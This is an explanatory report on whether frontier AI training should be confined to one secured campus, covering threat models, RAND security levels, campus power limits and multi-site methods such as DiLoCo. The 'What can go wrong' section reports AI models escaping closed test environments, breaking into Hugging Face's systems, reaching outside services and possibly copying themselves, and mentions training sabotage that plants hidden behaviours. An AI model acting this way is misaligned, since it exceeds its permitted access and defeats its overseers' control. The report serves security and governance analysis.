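# Whether Security Justifies Confining Frontier AI Training to a Single Campus

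## What is the choice between one campus and several linked sites?

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. It uses many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and the chips draw so much electricity that the industry now measures its largest sites in gigawatts (billions of watts). A developer can put all the chips on one campus, meaning one or more data center buildings on a single property inside one physical perimeter. Or it can use linked-site training, in which several campuses share one run and exchange partial results over long-distance fiber.

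This choice used to depend mostly on electricity and engineering, but security now matters too. The US research organization RAND (2024) argued that companies had always had commercial reasons to guard their models, and that the possible national security importance of future models added a public reason. Whether a heavily guarded single campus is the best answer depends on how training works, what the guards are meant to prevent, and who is trying to get in.

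### What a training run does

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed plan for doing arithmetic with them, called an architecture. Training sets the weights. In the first phase, pretraining, the model processes a batch of text split into tokens (fragments of words) and predicts the next token at each point. The computer then calculates how to change each weight slightly to improve those predictions. Together, these changes are called the gradient. The program applies them and repeats the process with the next batch.

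The gradient holds one correction per weight, so it is about as large as the model. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion weights, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an October 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It was the largest model whose training details the group knew. At two bytes per number, the weights take up about 4 terabytes, and so does each gradient.

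A second phase, reinforcement learning, usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favor the behavior that scored well. Many of these tasks have the model run code or use software tools, so it sometimes acts on a network while it is still being trained.

No single chip could do this work fast enough to be useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of up to 63 million tokens, or roughly 47 million words, for each update of the weights. Engineers therefore split every batch among groups of chips. In the simplest scheme, data parallelism, each group keeps a full copy of the weights, processes its share of the batch and computes a partial gradient. The groups must then combine their partial gradients, a step called synchronization, before they update the weights. Without it, each copy would learn from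 different text and drift away from the rest, leaving the lab with many poorly trained models instead of one good one.

Engineers can also divide a model's layers among chips, or divide a single large multiplication. The linked-site run that Epoch AI sketched uses these methods only within each site and data parallelism between them. The sites would still synchronize about every five seconds for 100 days. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because chips can generate many attempts in parallel.

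### Isolation and location

A training network's isolation is easy to confuse with its location. An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Location is whether the machines stand inside one perimeter or several. A lab can isolate a network that spans several sites, or connect a single-campus network to the internet.

A network can be isolated without being confined to one site. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of security rules for labs that expect to face the most capable states. It calls for a network with no external connections, but allows that network to span distant facilities joined by encrypted links, including data centers and remote offices in a city such as San Francisco. A single fenced campus, by contrast, can have internet connections running into every building.

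*OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, published by Business Standard, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI restarted training its most advanced models after a pause and did so without internet access. That decision leaves open how many sites take part in the training. OpenAI had also found that a few remaining connections could undermine isolation. After an incident in July, it had cut back its training environments' outside links but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. When it set AI agents to probe these services, they found vulnerabilities in almost every one that gave them limited forms of internet access.

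Companies that link campuses lay dedicated fiber for training traffic because the public internet is far too slow. Epoch AI calculated that an ordinary 10-gigabit business connection could send the gradients of a model with only 560 million weights in one second. A dedicated line keeps the gradients off the internet, but it can give a misleading impression of isolation because the computers at either end may still have other connections.

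These distinctions leave three arrangements to compare.

With one isolated campus, all the chips and every working copy of the weights sit inside one perimeter. No cable leads to an outside network, so gradients never leave the property. People, spare parts, software and training data still have to come in.

Several campuses can share one isolated network, with encrypted lines between the sites and no connection to the internet. The gradients then cross land that the lab does not guard. Thiergart and colleagues permit such a network but confine each weight enclave, the inner zone where systems can read the weights, to a single facility.

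Several campuses on ordinary connected networks can share a training run while some of their machines stay connected to the outside world. Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, and NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-weight model between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft has described a network of large data centers in different regions for training across sites. A developer that links its sites still has to isolate them from the outside world as a separate step.

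A fourth combination is one campus with ordinary connections, which a lab gets if it gathers its chips in one place and changes nothing else. The number of sites makes little difference to an intruder who arrives through the network, so this case does little to support the argument for a single campus. The term "decentralized training" often makes people think first of volunteers or small firms that pool their computers over the public internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) separates that practice from a single company's linked gigawatt campuses, and only the company campuses matter here.

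### What can go wrong

Security engineers usually group their aims under confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (preventing tampering) and availability (keeping the system working when its owner needs it). Thiergart and colleagues adopt all three for frontier models.

Weight theft is rightly the confidentiality failure that worries most people, because whoever copies the weights has the model. RAND's report cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief pays only the running cost. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) added that the thief can also remove the developer's safety training.

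A lab can lock up model weights in one place, but the knowledge of how to build them is harder to contain. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that this knowledge is found in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. They also argue that a stolen technique can be worth more than a stolen model, since a rival with enough chips and engineers can apply it to every model it builds afterwards. Concentrating the chips on one campus does little to protect this knowledge, so the case for a single campus rests on protecting the weights.

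Covert corruption is the failure of integrity. An attacker alters the training data, the software or the weights, and the finished model performs worse than it should or carries a hidden behavior. Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the draft standard, stressed in her talk that this sabotage may be very hard to detect and may work only gradually, so that a lab wastes months of computing before anyone suspects it. A state whose models are already as good as its rival's has less reason to steal them, but just as much reason to slow the rival down. Defenses are weak. Thiergart and colleagues concede that reliably detecting malicious content in training data is still an open research problem.

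Availability fails when someone destroys the chips, buildings or power supply, or puts them out of use for months. Thiergart argued that the incentive to do this rises steeply if AI systems begin to do most AI research themselves, because a lab that loses its machines then might never catch up. She acknowledged that nobody knows how long a lab would have to recover ("days, weeks, months"), and her argument depends on the expectation of very fast progress. If progress is slower, losing a campus would be an expensive delay.

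The last threat is the model itself, which may act outside its permitted environment by reaching systems that its developer had closed to it, interfering with research or copying itself elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues class this as a form of insider threat, although their first draft contains no measures specific to it and relies on the overlap with defenses against states. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, according to Business Standard, an agent system in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep off the internet. OpenAI wrote in August that immediately after the July incident it had paused work in its research clusters wherever frontier models could run code or use tools with a path to the internet. Cutting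 connections addresses this threat far more directly than putting the chips on one campus.

### Security levels and attackers

The amount of protection needed depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 report sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class each should withstand. The table condenses the attacker definitions, as reprinted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

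| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Typical actors | Level that should withstand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders, who have less money and more access | SL3 |
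| OC4 | 100 people from several trades, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

An OC5 operation has ten times as many people as an OC4 operation and a hundred times the budget. Thiergart and colleagues take OC5 as their main adversary, and describe it as comparable to about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion and can draw on state infrastructure and on access that the state's services have built up over decades. They chiefly have in mind a lab close to fully automating AI research, which a state might consider worth such an effort. Their task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months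 of deciding to.

RAND writes that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" all or most of its attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. SL5 also requires a completely isolated network for weights outside production use, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. Some of the 32 experts RAND interviewed thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Thiergart's own impression in May 2025 was that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but that impression is now more than a year old.

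RAND's security levels measure protection against the theft, copying or mimicry of model weights, and most of its analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government that wants to take the weights in secret. RAND's list of threats includes armed break-ins and military takeover, but as ways to get the weights. A campus could therefore meet RAND's SL5 and still be easy to destroy, which matters a great deal when choosing between one campus and several. Thiergart and colleagues use SL5 more broadly, to include integrity and availability, but their building requirements still depend on whether a lab is defending against theft alone or also against sabotage.

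### The dispute

A lab worried most about theft has reason to keep the weights in as few places as possible and to avoid long-distance links. Every added site brings more staff, doors and machines that might expose the weights, and every link must repeatedly carry as much data as the model itself contains. A lab worried about a shortage of electricity, or about losing everything in a single attack, has reason to spread out. It is easier to find ten one-gigawatt sites than one ten-gigawatt site, as Epoch AI argues, and an attacker would have to disable several places to stop all the work. But each link is another thing that can fail, and a run that depends on every site stops when one of them does. Several campuses on one isolated network might satisfy both kinds of lab if the links are secure, but Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether long-distance connections can hold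 against a capable state, even with several encryption devices in series.

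## How large a training run can the power supply of one campus support?

A campus's compute ceiling, the largest training run it can complete, depends on how many chips its power supply can support, how fast those chips work and how long the lab lets them run.

### The largest campuses in late 2026

Most published figures for AI campuses are estimates by Epoch AI, based on satellite images, permits and company documents. Its latest ranking, *Data centers*, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, first at 1,246 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Elon Musk's AI company.

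| Campus | Owner of the chips | IT power | Computing capacity (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment needs. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent, so Colossus 2 needs between 1.5 and 1.9 GW in total. An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip.

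These figures are rough. Epoch AI believes its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, and it revises them often. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, a chart dated November 6, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle. Epoch AI also treats buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, so some of its sites may be too spread out for a single perimeter, which could then enclose less power than the table suggests.

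Much larger sites are under construction. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. It expects New Carlisle to reach 1,925 MW that year, OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico 1,750 MW and Meta's Hyperion 1,632 MW. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) put New Carlisle's eventual draw at 2.2 GW, which fits Epoch AI's estimate once cooling is added. The developer Crusoe says its 1.8 GW project in Wyoming could grow to 10 GW, but no planned site on Epoch AI's list comes near half that size.

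### From power to training compute

In its 2025 study of linked-site training, Epoch AI calculated how much training 10 GW would support, and the same method works for a single campus of any size. It started with NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips that draws 132 kilowatts. Epoch AI added 10 percent for other computing equipment and multiplied the result by 1.35 to cover cooling and other overhead. Each rack therefore needs about 196 kilowatts, so 10 GW can run about 51,000 racks.

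At the 8-bit precision that Epoch AI assumed, each rack can perform up to 3.6 × 10¹⁷ floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second, so all 51,000 racks together could reach about 2 × 10²² FLOP per second. At that speed, they would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so Epoch AI assumed that only 30 percent of the theoretical maximum goes into training, which is about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

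The table scales Epoch AI's case down to smaller campuses and gives training compute in units of 10²⁷ FLOP (a billion billion billion operations). The last column compares each result with the training run for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, which used about 0.5 units and is the largest run whose size Epoch AI considers known.

| Total campus power, including cooling | GB200 racks | 100-day run (units of 10²⁷ FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
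|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 5,100 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 2 GW | 10,200 | 9.5 | 19 |
| 5 GW | 25,500 | 24 | 48 |
| 10 GW | 51,000 | 48 | 95 |

The ceiling depends heavily on the 30 percent figure. Epoch AI found values between 17 and 55 percent for past models, which would put the ceiling of a 1 GW campus between 2.7 and 8.7 units. Grok 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each took roughly 100 days to train, but a lab willing to train for 200 days could do twice as much computation on the same campus.

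The ceiling also depends on the choice of chip. The New Carlisle site uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts its capacity at 1.62 × 10²¹ operations per second. On the same assumptions of 100 days and 30 percent, it could complete a run of 4.2 units. Colossus 2, whose NVIDIA chips provide about 50 percent more computing per megawatt, has a ceiling of about 7.6 units.

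A campus can support a larger training run without more power if its owner replaces the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year, so the same electricity should support about twice as much training after two years. But new chips are expensive. For the 10 GW case, Epoch AI estimated that the racks would cost about $150 billion and data center construction about $90 billion.

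### When the ceiling starts to matter

By these figures, a 1 GW campus could repeat the Grok 4 run in under 11 days, and Colossus 2 could do it in about a week.

Estimates for newer models are much less certain. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, for example, labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 (0.15 units) "speculative". In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Nesov (2026) estimated the pretraining of the largest 2026 models at about 1.3 units and guessed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was one of them. A 1 GW campus would need about 27 days for a pretraining run of that size.

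The historical trend suggests a higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If growth had continued at that pace after Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, a run in November 2026 would take a little over 4 units. Such a run would occupy a 1 GW campus for about 90 days and Colossus 2 for nearly 60.

So today's runs seem to fit on one campus if the lab has the campus to itself, but labs often share. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, the coding-software company Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of the site. A company with a third of the capacity could train with at most about 2.5 units, enough for Nesov's estimate but not for the trend.

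Labs also need chips for experiments and reinforcement learning. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that labs want to test their methods thoroughly before committing to a long and costly pretraining run. Nesov's figure leaves out reinforcement learning. A lab that rents part of a large campus could already be short of capacity, even though the whole campus is large enough.

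Around 2028, the largest pretraining runs seem likely to start needing more compute than any single campus can supply. Nesov expects them to need about 20 units that year. Hyperion has the highest projected capacity of any known campus. Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*, whose observations end in May 2026, projected that Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028, enough for about 19 units in 100 days.

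Both figures could be badly off. Nesov warns that predictions of this kind hold only as long as current methods do. Epoch AI also revises its projections. On October 30, it cut its forecast for a site in Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100 equivalents to 2.3 million, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The same proportional cut to the Hyperion forecast would lower that site's ceiling to about 12 units.

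The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The computing used in training runs has grown faster, fivefold a year, but partly because runs have become longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the increase since 2018 to longer runs and suggests that this lengthening may end after 2027. Without it, the computing used in runs would have grown about threefold a year, roughly in step with the largest sites. If runs stop getting longer, single campuses could keep up as long as companies continue to build them at the recent pace.

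The power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the largest campus would have about 4.3 GW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, but the largest one that Epoch AI lists for that date has 2.3 GW. However, Epoch AI counts only sites where construction has begun, and Colossus 2 went from cleared land to 946 MW in under 16 months, so a company could still start and finish a larger campus in time.

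One campus looks less and less likely to be enough in later years. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* describes a forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, that a leading run could need more than 4 GW by 2030. Nesov estimates 220 units for 2031. Even if chips improve by 40 percent a year until then, a 100-day run of that size would take about 6 GW, more than twice what the finished Wisconsin campus is likely to draw.

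### What limits the power at one site

A company that wants a large grid connection must wait for the grid operator to process its request, which takes more than 55 months for requests above 200 MW, according to Epoch AI. At that speed, a company that applied in November 2026 would get its answer in mid-2031. Some of the competing demand for power may not be real. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) describes "phantom data centers", projects that request power without firm plans to build.

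The power also has to reach the site. The highest-capacity lines in the US, 765-kilovolt corridors with two circuits, carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, so no single corridor could supply a 10 GW campus. A 3 GW campus would use nearly half of one corridor's capacity. China, India and the EU have built direct-current lines, some of which carry more than 10 GW. Spare capacity at existing power plants would not easily solve the problem either. Epoch AI searched for US gas plants with spare capacity, and the best it found was the Rock Springs plant in Maryland, with about 800 MW, which is less than Colossus 2 needs for its computers alone.

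Utilities have reason to be cautious about serving one enormous customer. They may have to build lines and substations that nobody else needs, and they could lose heavily if demand for AI fell or the customer went bankrupt. Epoch AI thinks this risk is probably one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger technology companies to build their data centers. John Ketchum, chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some sites could readily support 1 GW, but that it would "take some work" to support 5 GW.

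A very large load can also destabilize the grid. Training draws fairly steady power, but demand from research and from running finished models varies much more, and large groups of AI chips can cause swings of hundreds of megawatts. Grid operators have to balance these swings with other generators, which is easier if the same load is divided among several regions.

To avoid waiting for the grid, companies can generate electricity themselves, usually with gas turbines. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned data center that would generate more than 1 GW off the grid, partly because that much gas needs a major pipeline. Colossus 2 has probably passed 1 GW since then. By June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the site's power generation could support about 900 MW of IT power, or more than 1 GW with cooling. The campus depends on some turbines outside its own grounds, across the state border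 in Mississippi, where xAI may have hoped to get approval sooner.

Generating power next to a city has drawn opposition. According to Baxtel's *xAI*, a page in a trade directory of data centers, the Southern Environmental Law Center and other groups were preparing in February 2026 to sue xAI over turbines that ran without permits. On October 6, Memphis city councilors voted 7 to 5 to postpone, for the second time, a decision on a 12-month ban on new data centers. Opposition has also arisen in Wilmington, Ohio, where the planning commission shelved an Amazon project because of "unanswered questions", GlobeSt reported.

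Money helps most with construction and equipment. xAI bought a warehouse in March 2025 and had 200 MW running there six months later, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. The article also said that xAI had secured enough power to add more than a gigawatt within the quarter. Epoch AI's timeline shows that the site was still at 239 MW in January 2026 and approached a gigawatt only in June. The site still grew much faster than New Carlisle, where Amazon began clearing land in February 2024 and passed 1 GW of IT power only in October 2026.

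A rich customer can presumably also reassure a utility by paying for new lines in advance or guaranteeing that it will buy the power. Another way to get connected is to accept less power at peak times. Norris and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Epoch AI cites, found 76 GW of spare capacity in the US grid for data centers that agree to cut back for the equivalent of 22 hours a year. Cutting back that little would barely slow a training run, but the spare capacity is spread across the country.

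Money is less help with the order of the grid queue, the route of a high-voltage line or a hostile city council. It can pay for ways around the queue, but those bring disputes of their own, as the Memphis turbines did. Several Epoch AI researchers argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Colossus 2 supports their argument at 1 GW, but no company has yet put 5 GW on one site.

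### Europe's lower ceiling

The limits are tighter in Europe. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, a July 2026 RAND study, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele conclude that no single European site has enough power for frontier training and that grid construction is slow. They recommend that Europe prepare to train across borders on several linked sites. Utilities are more willing to commit power to a group of smaller sites than to a single campus of several gigawatts. The smaller sites can also apply for power at the same time, each in its own country, so the group may get its power years before one large site would.

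The study acknowledges that linking sites would not add chips, and Europe has few. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele count about 123,000 H100 equivalents in operation there at the beginning of 2026, against 1.4 million in the United States. Colossus 2 alone now has twelve times the European count. If all the European chips worked on the same run for 100 days at 30 percent utilization, they would complete about 0.6 units, slightly more than Grok 4 took.

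The study's US count looks low, since Epoch AI's table already showed more than 1.6 million H100 equivalents at just five US sites by the end of 2025. The gap with Europe may therefore be even wider than the study suggests. Its forecast for 2030 is 3.2 million in Europe and at least 19.4 million in the United States.

A rule confining frontier training to one campus might therefore not constrain an American lab until about 2028, but it would prevent a European lab from starting frontier training until someone built a campus far larger than any in Europe now.

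### What companies have built

Epoch AI predicted in October 2025 that companies would train on single campuses for as long as they could get enough power there, because using one site makes a run simpler and allows training methods that need heavy communication between chips. It thought that runs above 10 GW would probably use several sites of up to a few gigawatts each.

Most of what has happened since fits this prediction. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have both passed 1 GW, and Microsoft is building a campus of more than 2 GW in Wisconsin. Google, which had spread its computing across many medium-sized sites, now plans a much larger one. In Epoch AI's table, Google's largest site had about 310,000 H100 equivalents in mid-2026, and another, called Goodnight, is projected to reach 2 million in October 2027.

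Google's earlier choices fit less well. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) reported in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Google had trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centers, at a time when no AI site was near 1 GW. They also described four Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, three about 15 miles apart and the fourth about 50 miles away, that together would form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. Google had been building large campuses for more than a decade, so linking the ones it already had may have been the quickest way to get more computing power. Even so, by mid-2026 the parts of these four campuses that Epoch AI tracks had only about half a million H100 equivalents between them, fewer than New Carlisle alone.

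Microsoft is building some of the largest single campuses while preparing a network to train across them. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI planned to connect very large campuses for runs across the country. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's Stargate program to exceed 9 GW by 2029, but across seven US sites that average about 1.3 GW each. To put most of that power into a single training run, OpenAI would have to link the sites.

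## How does a training run work across several sites?

A lab that trains across several campuses has to divide the run so that little data crosses the long lines between them. Splitting a single large multiplication between campuses would send too much data, because the chips must exchange partial results many times in every step. NVIDIA recommends keeping such work inside one data center. Between data centers, where a signal often takes 20 milliseconds or more to arrive, it favors data parallelism or splitting the model by layers.

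### One update from several sites

Data parallelism works between sites as it does between groups of chips. The lab divides each batch among the sites in proportion to their computing capacity, so that all sites finish their partial gradients at about the same time.

Sites usually combine their gradients in a ring. With three sites, each splits its gradient into three parts. The first site sends its part one to the second, which adds its own part one and sends the sum to the third. The third adds its own part one and sends the completed sum around the ring to the other two. Parts two and three start from the other sites at the same time, so every link is in use. All three sites then hold the same combined gradient and apply the same update, so their weights are identical again.

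In Epoch AI's version of the ring, each link carries (M − 1)/M × N × 16 bits in each direction per step, where M is the number of sites and N is the number of model weights, stored at 16 bits each. The fraction is close to 1 for any large ring, so each link carries about one full gradient in each direction per step, whether the ring has 10 sites or 50.

Apart from rounding, the result is the same update that a single site would have computed from the whole batch. The lab loses only the time that synchronization adds.

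### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

To find out how much time that is, Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10 GW training run across linked sites. The design places a data center beside each of 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and connects the sites with 4,800 km of fiber. Epoch AI does not expect these particular plants to be available, but uses them as examples of places where a company could probably find that much power.

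The hypothetical model has 72 trillion weights, 36 times as many as Llama 4 Behemoth, and uses about 4 trillion of them for any one token. It trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI left out reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which are easier to spread across sites, to test the hardest case.

The time available for each step depends on the batch size. Larger batches give a more accurate gradient, but beyond a certain size the extra text adds little. Epoch AI estimated that size at 1.1 billion tokens for this run by extrapolating from a 2025 study by Bergsma and colleagues. The lab would then need about 1.8 million steps, or one every 4.8 seconds to finish in 100 days.

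Epoch AI allowed synchronization to take 5 percent of a step, or about 250 milliseconds. Even if the chips did nothing during the exchange, a 100-day run would then last at most five days longer. The exchange has two parts:

- Signals in fiber take 5 microseconds per kilometer, which comes to 24 milliseconds for 4,800 km. The switches add very little.
- A gradient of 72 trillion numbers at 16 bits each is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). A link of 6 petabits per second needs about 190 milliseconds to send it.

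The total is about 220 milliseconds, which is within the limit. No existing long-distance cable comes near the required speed. MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, carries 200 terabits per second, a thirtieth of what is required. But building the network costs $410 million, less than half a percent of the $90 billion for building the data centers. Burying the fiber costs about $53,000 per kilometer and the fiber itself another $6,700, or roughly $290 million in all. The optical switches, about 240 per site, add $120 million.

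Distance matters little in this calculation. Doubling the length of the fiber would add only 24 milliseconds, and the exchange would still just fit. Bandwidth matters much more, but at these prices doubling it would cost only about $150 million, because the expensive part is the digging, which the company would already have done.

The weak point is the batch size, which nobody has tested at this scale. If batches larger than DeepSeek V3's 63 million tokens gave no benefit, the 10 GW run would need an update every 0.27 seconds, and a 220-millisecond exchange would take nearly as long as the computation. The 5 percent limit would then be 14 milliseconds, which is less time than the signal needs to travel 4,800 km, so no amount of bandwidth could meet it. The lab could still reduce the delay by sending parts of the gradient before the step ends, which Epoch AI's estimate does not include. Epoch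 AI also assumes that coordination inside each site is solved, and that the chips and software are those of 2025.

### Synchronizing less often

A lab with slower links, or with training steps too short to fit an exchange between sites, can let the sites' copies of the model diverge temporarily. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google researchers introduced in 2023. Each site starts from the same weights and trains alone on its own data for a set number of steps, such as 30. The sites then average the changes in their weights and treat the average as the gradient for one larger update, which also carries over some of the direction of earlier updates. Every site replaces its weights with the result and starts again.

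The sites now exchange a model-sized set of numbers once every 30 steps instead of every step, but the model is no longer guaranteed to learn the same thing as it would on one campus. Between exchanges, each site trains without the others' latest updates.

The loss in quality seems to be small, at least in small models. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared models of up to 10 billion weights, trained with DiLoCo and with ordinary data parallelism, on how well they predicted text they had not seen. With two copies training separately, the largest DiLoCo model's errors were 0.19 percent smaller than the ordinary model's. With four copies, they were 0.29 percent larger. With eight copies, errors were 3.9 percent larger in the smallest model and 1.1 percent larger at 2.4 billion weights, the largest size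 tested with eight.

These percentages understate the difference, because language models' errors shrink very slowly as training grows. According to the trend Charles and colleagues fitted to their results, an ordinary run could match the four-copy model with about 6 percent less computation, and the eight-copy model with about 20 percent less. The gap narrowed steadily as the models grew, which is encouraging for large runs, but the trend may not hold for models a hundred times larger.

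The longest interval they tried between exchanges was 300 steps. Errors rose with the interval, but less in larger models. They also simulated the bandwidth needed to keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time for a model the size of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights. Ordinary data parallelism needed 687 gigabits per second. Exchanging every 100 steps lowered that to 72, and every 300 steps to 28.

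The original DiLoCo makes every site wait for the slowest one at each exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this wait. It divides the weights into 24 fragments and sends a different one at each step, so each fragment is sent once every 24 steps and the traffic stays even. After a short grace period for latecomers, a small central program collects the fragment from whichever groups of chips are ready. It computes the update, counting groups that have processed more text more heavily, and sends the new fragment back. The groups keep training throughout. A group that breaks down drops out of the average and later rejoins with a fresh copy of the model from another group. In this version the weights themselves travel between sites, one fragment at a time, which matters for theft.

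The team tested models of up to 9 billion weights with eight groups. A 5-billion-weight decoupled model averaged 69.8 in text tests, against 70.1 for ordinary training, and 58.8 in image tests, against 58.7. After a short round of further training, the decoupled model did worse than the ordinary one on a test of general knowledge (18.6 against 21.4) but much better in mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). Swings that large suggest the tests are too noisy to reveal a small difference. Sixteen groups did slightly worse than eight.

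These tests simulated the separation. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the announcement of the method, also describes a run with real separation. The team trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The run was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization over those links.

The largest model publicly trained with this family of methods has 72 billion weights. Volunteers trained it over the ordinary internet, and *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports results "broadly competitive" with those of similarly sized models trained on single clusters. One of the models that it matched, Llama 2, dates from 2023. The volunteers' run took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth as many as the Grok 4 run.

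### How performance falls with bandwidth and delay

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates what happens on slower links, using a simulator built from the published experiments. It assumes groups of chips with no more computing power than 16 H100s each, far smaller than any campus, and a run of 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth of the computation used for Grok 4. For each bandwidth, the simulator searches for the cheapest arrangement.

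| Bandwidth of each group | Groups needed | Steps between exchanges | Hardware cost (1 gigabit per second = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 300 megabits per second | 23 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 100 megabits per second | 34 | 19 | 2.4 |
| 30 megabits per second | 168 | 61 | 9 |
| 10 megabits per second | 3,082 | 4 | 216 |

Costs rise gently at first and then very steeply as the connections between groups slow. Rahman estimates that the run at 100 megabits per second would cost about three times as much as the same run in one place. At 10 megabits per second, the cheapest arrangement splits each copy of the model between groups, which changes the pattern of exchanges and needs thousands of groups. Delay had no significant effect, because at these speeds sending the data takes far longer than the signal takes to travel.

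Most of the lost performance comes from averaging many copies of the model that have drifted in different directions, which can waste between 10 and 85 percent of the computation, depending on the number of copies and the size of the model. The long intervals between exchanges waste 2 to 10 percent by themselves, and compressing the data wastes about 1 percent. A company with a few large campuses and its own fiber would avoid most of this loss, since it would have few copies to average and could exchange them often.

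The exact figures are not very reliable, because Rahman fitted the simulator to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times more copies. He considers most of these extrapolations pessimistic.

### What companies have done

Google has the clearest record of training a frontier model in more than one data center. Its paper on the first Gemini describes training on groups of 4,096 chips. Each group held one copy of the model and synchronized with the others at every step, both within and between data centers. But as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025) points out, it is unclear how many sites took part or how far apart they were.

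Google trained Gemini 2.5 using data parallelism between several buildings, but Epoch AI suspects that there were only two to four of them, close together and perhaps all on one campus in New Albany, Ohio. If a single fence surrounds them, Gemini 2.5 is not an example of training across several campuses. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters at once, but those clusters could also have been close together.

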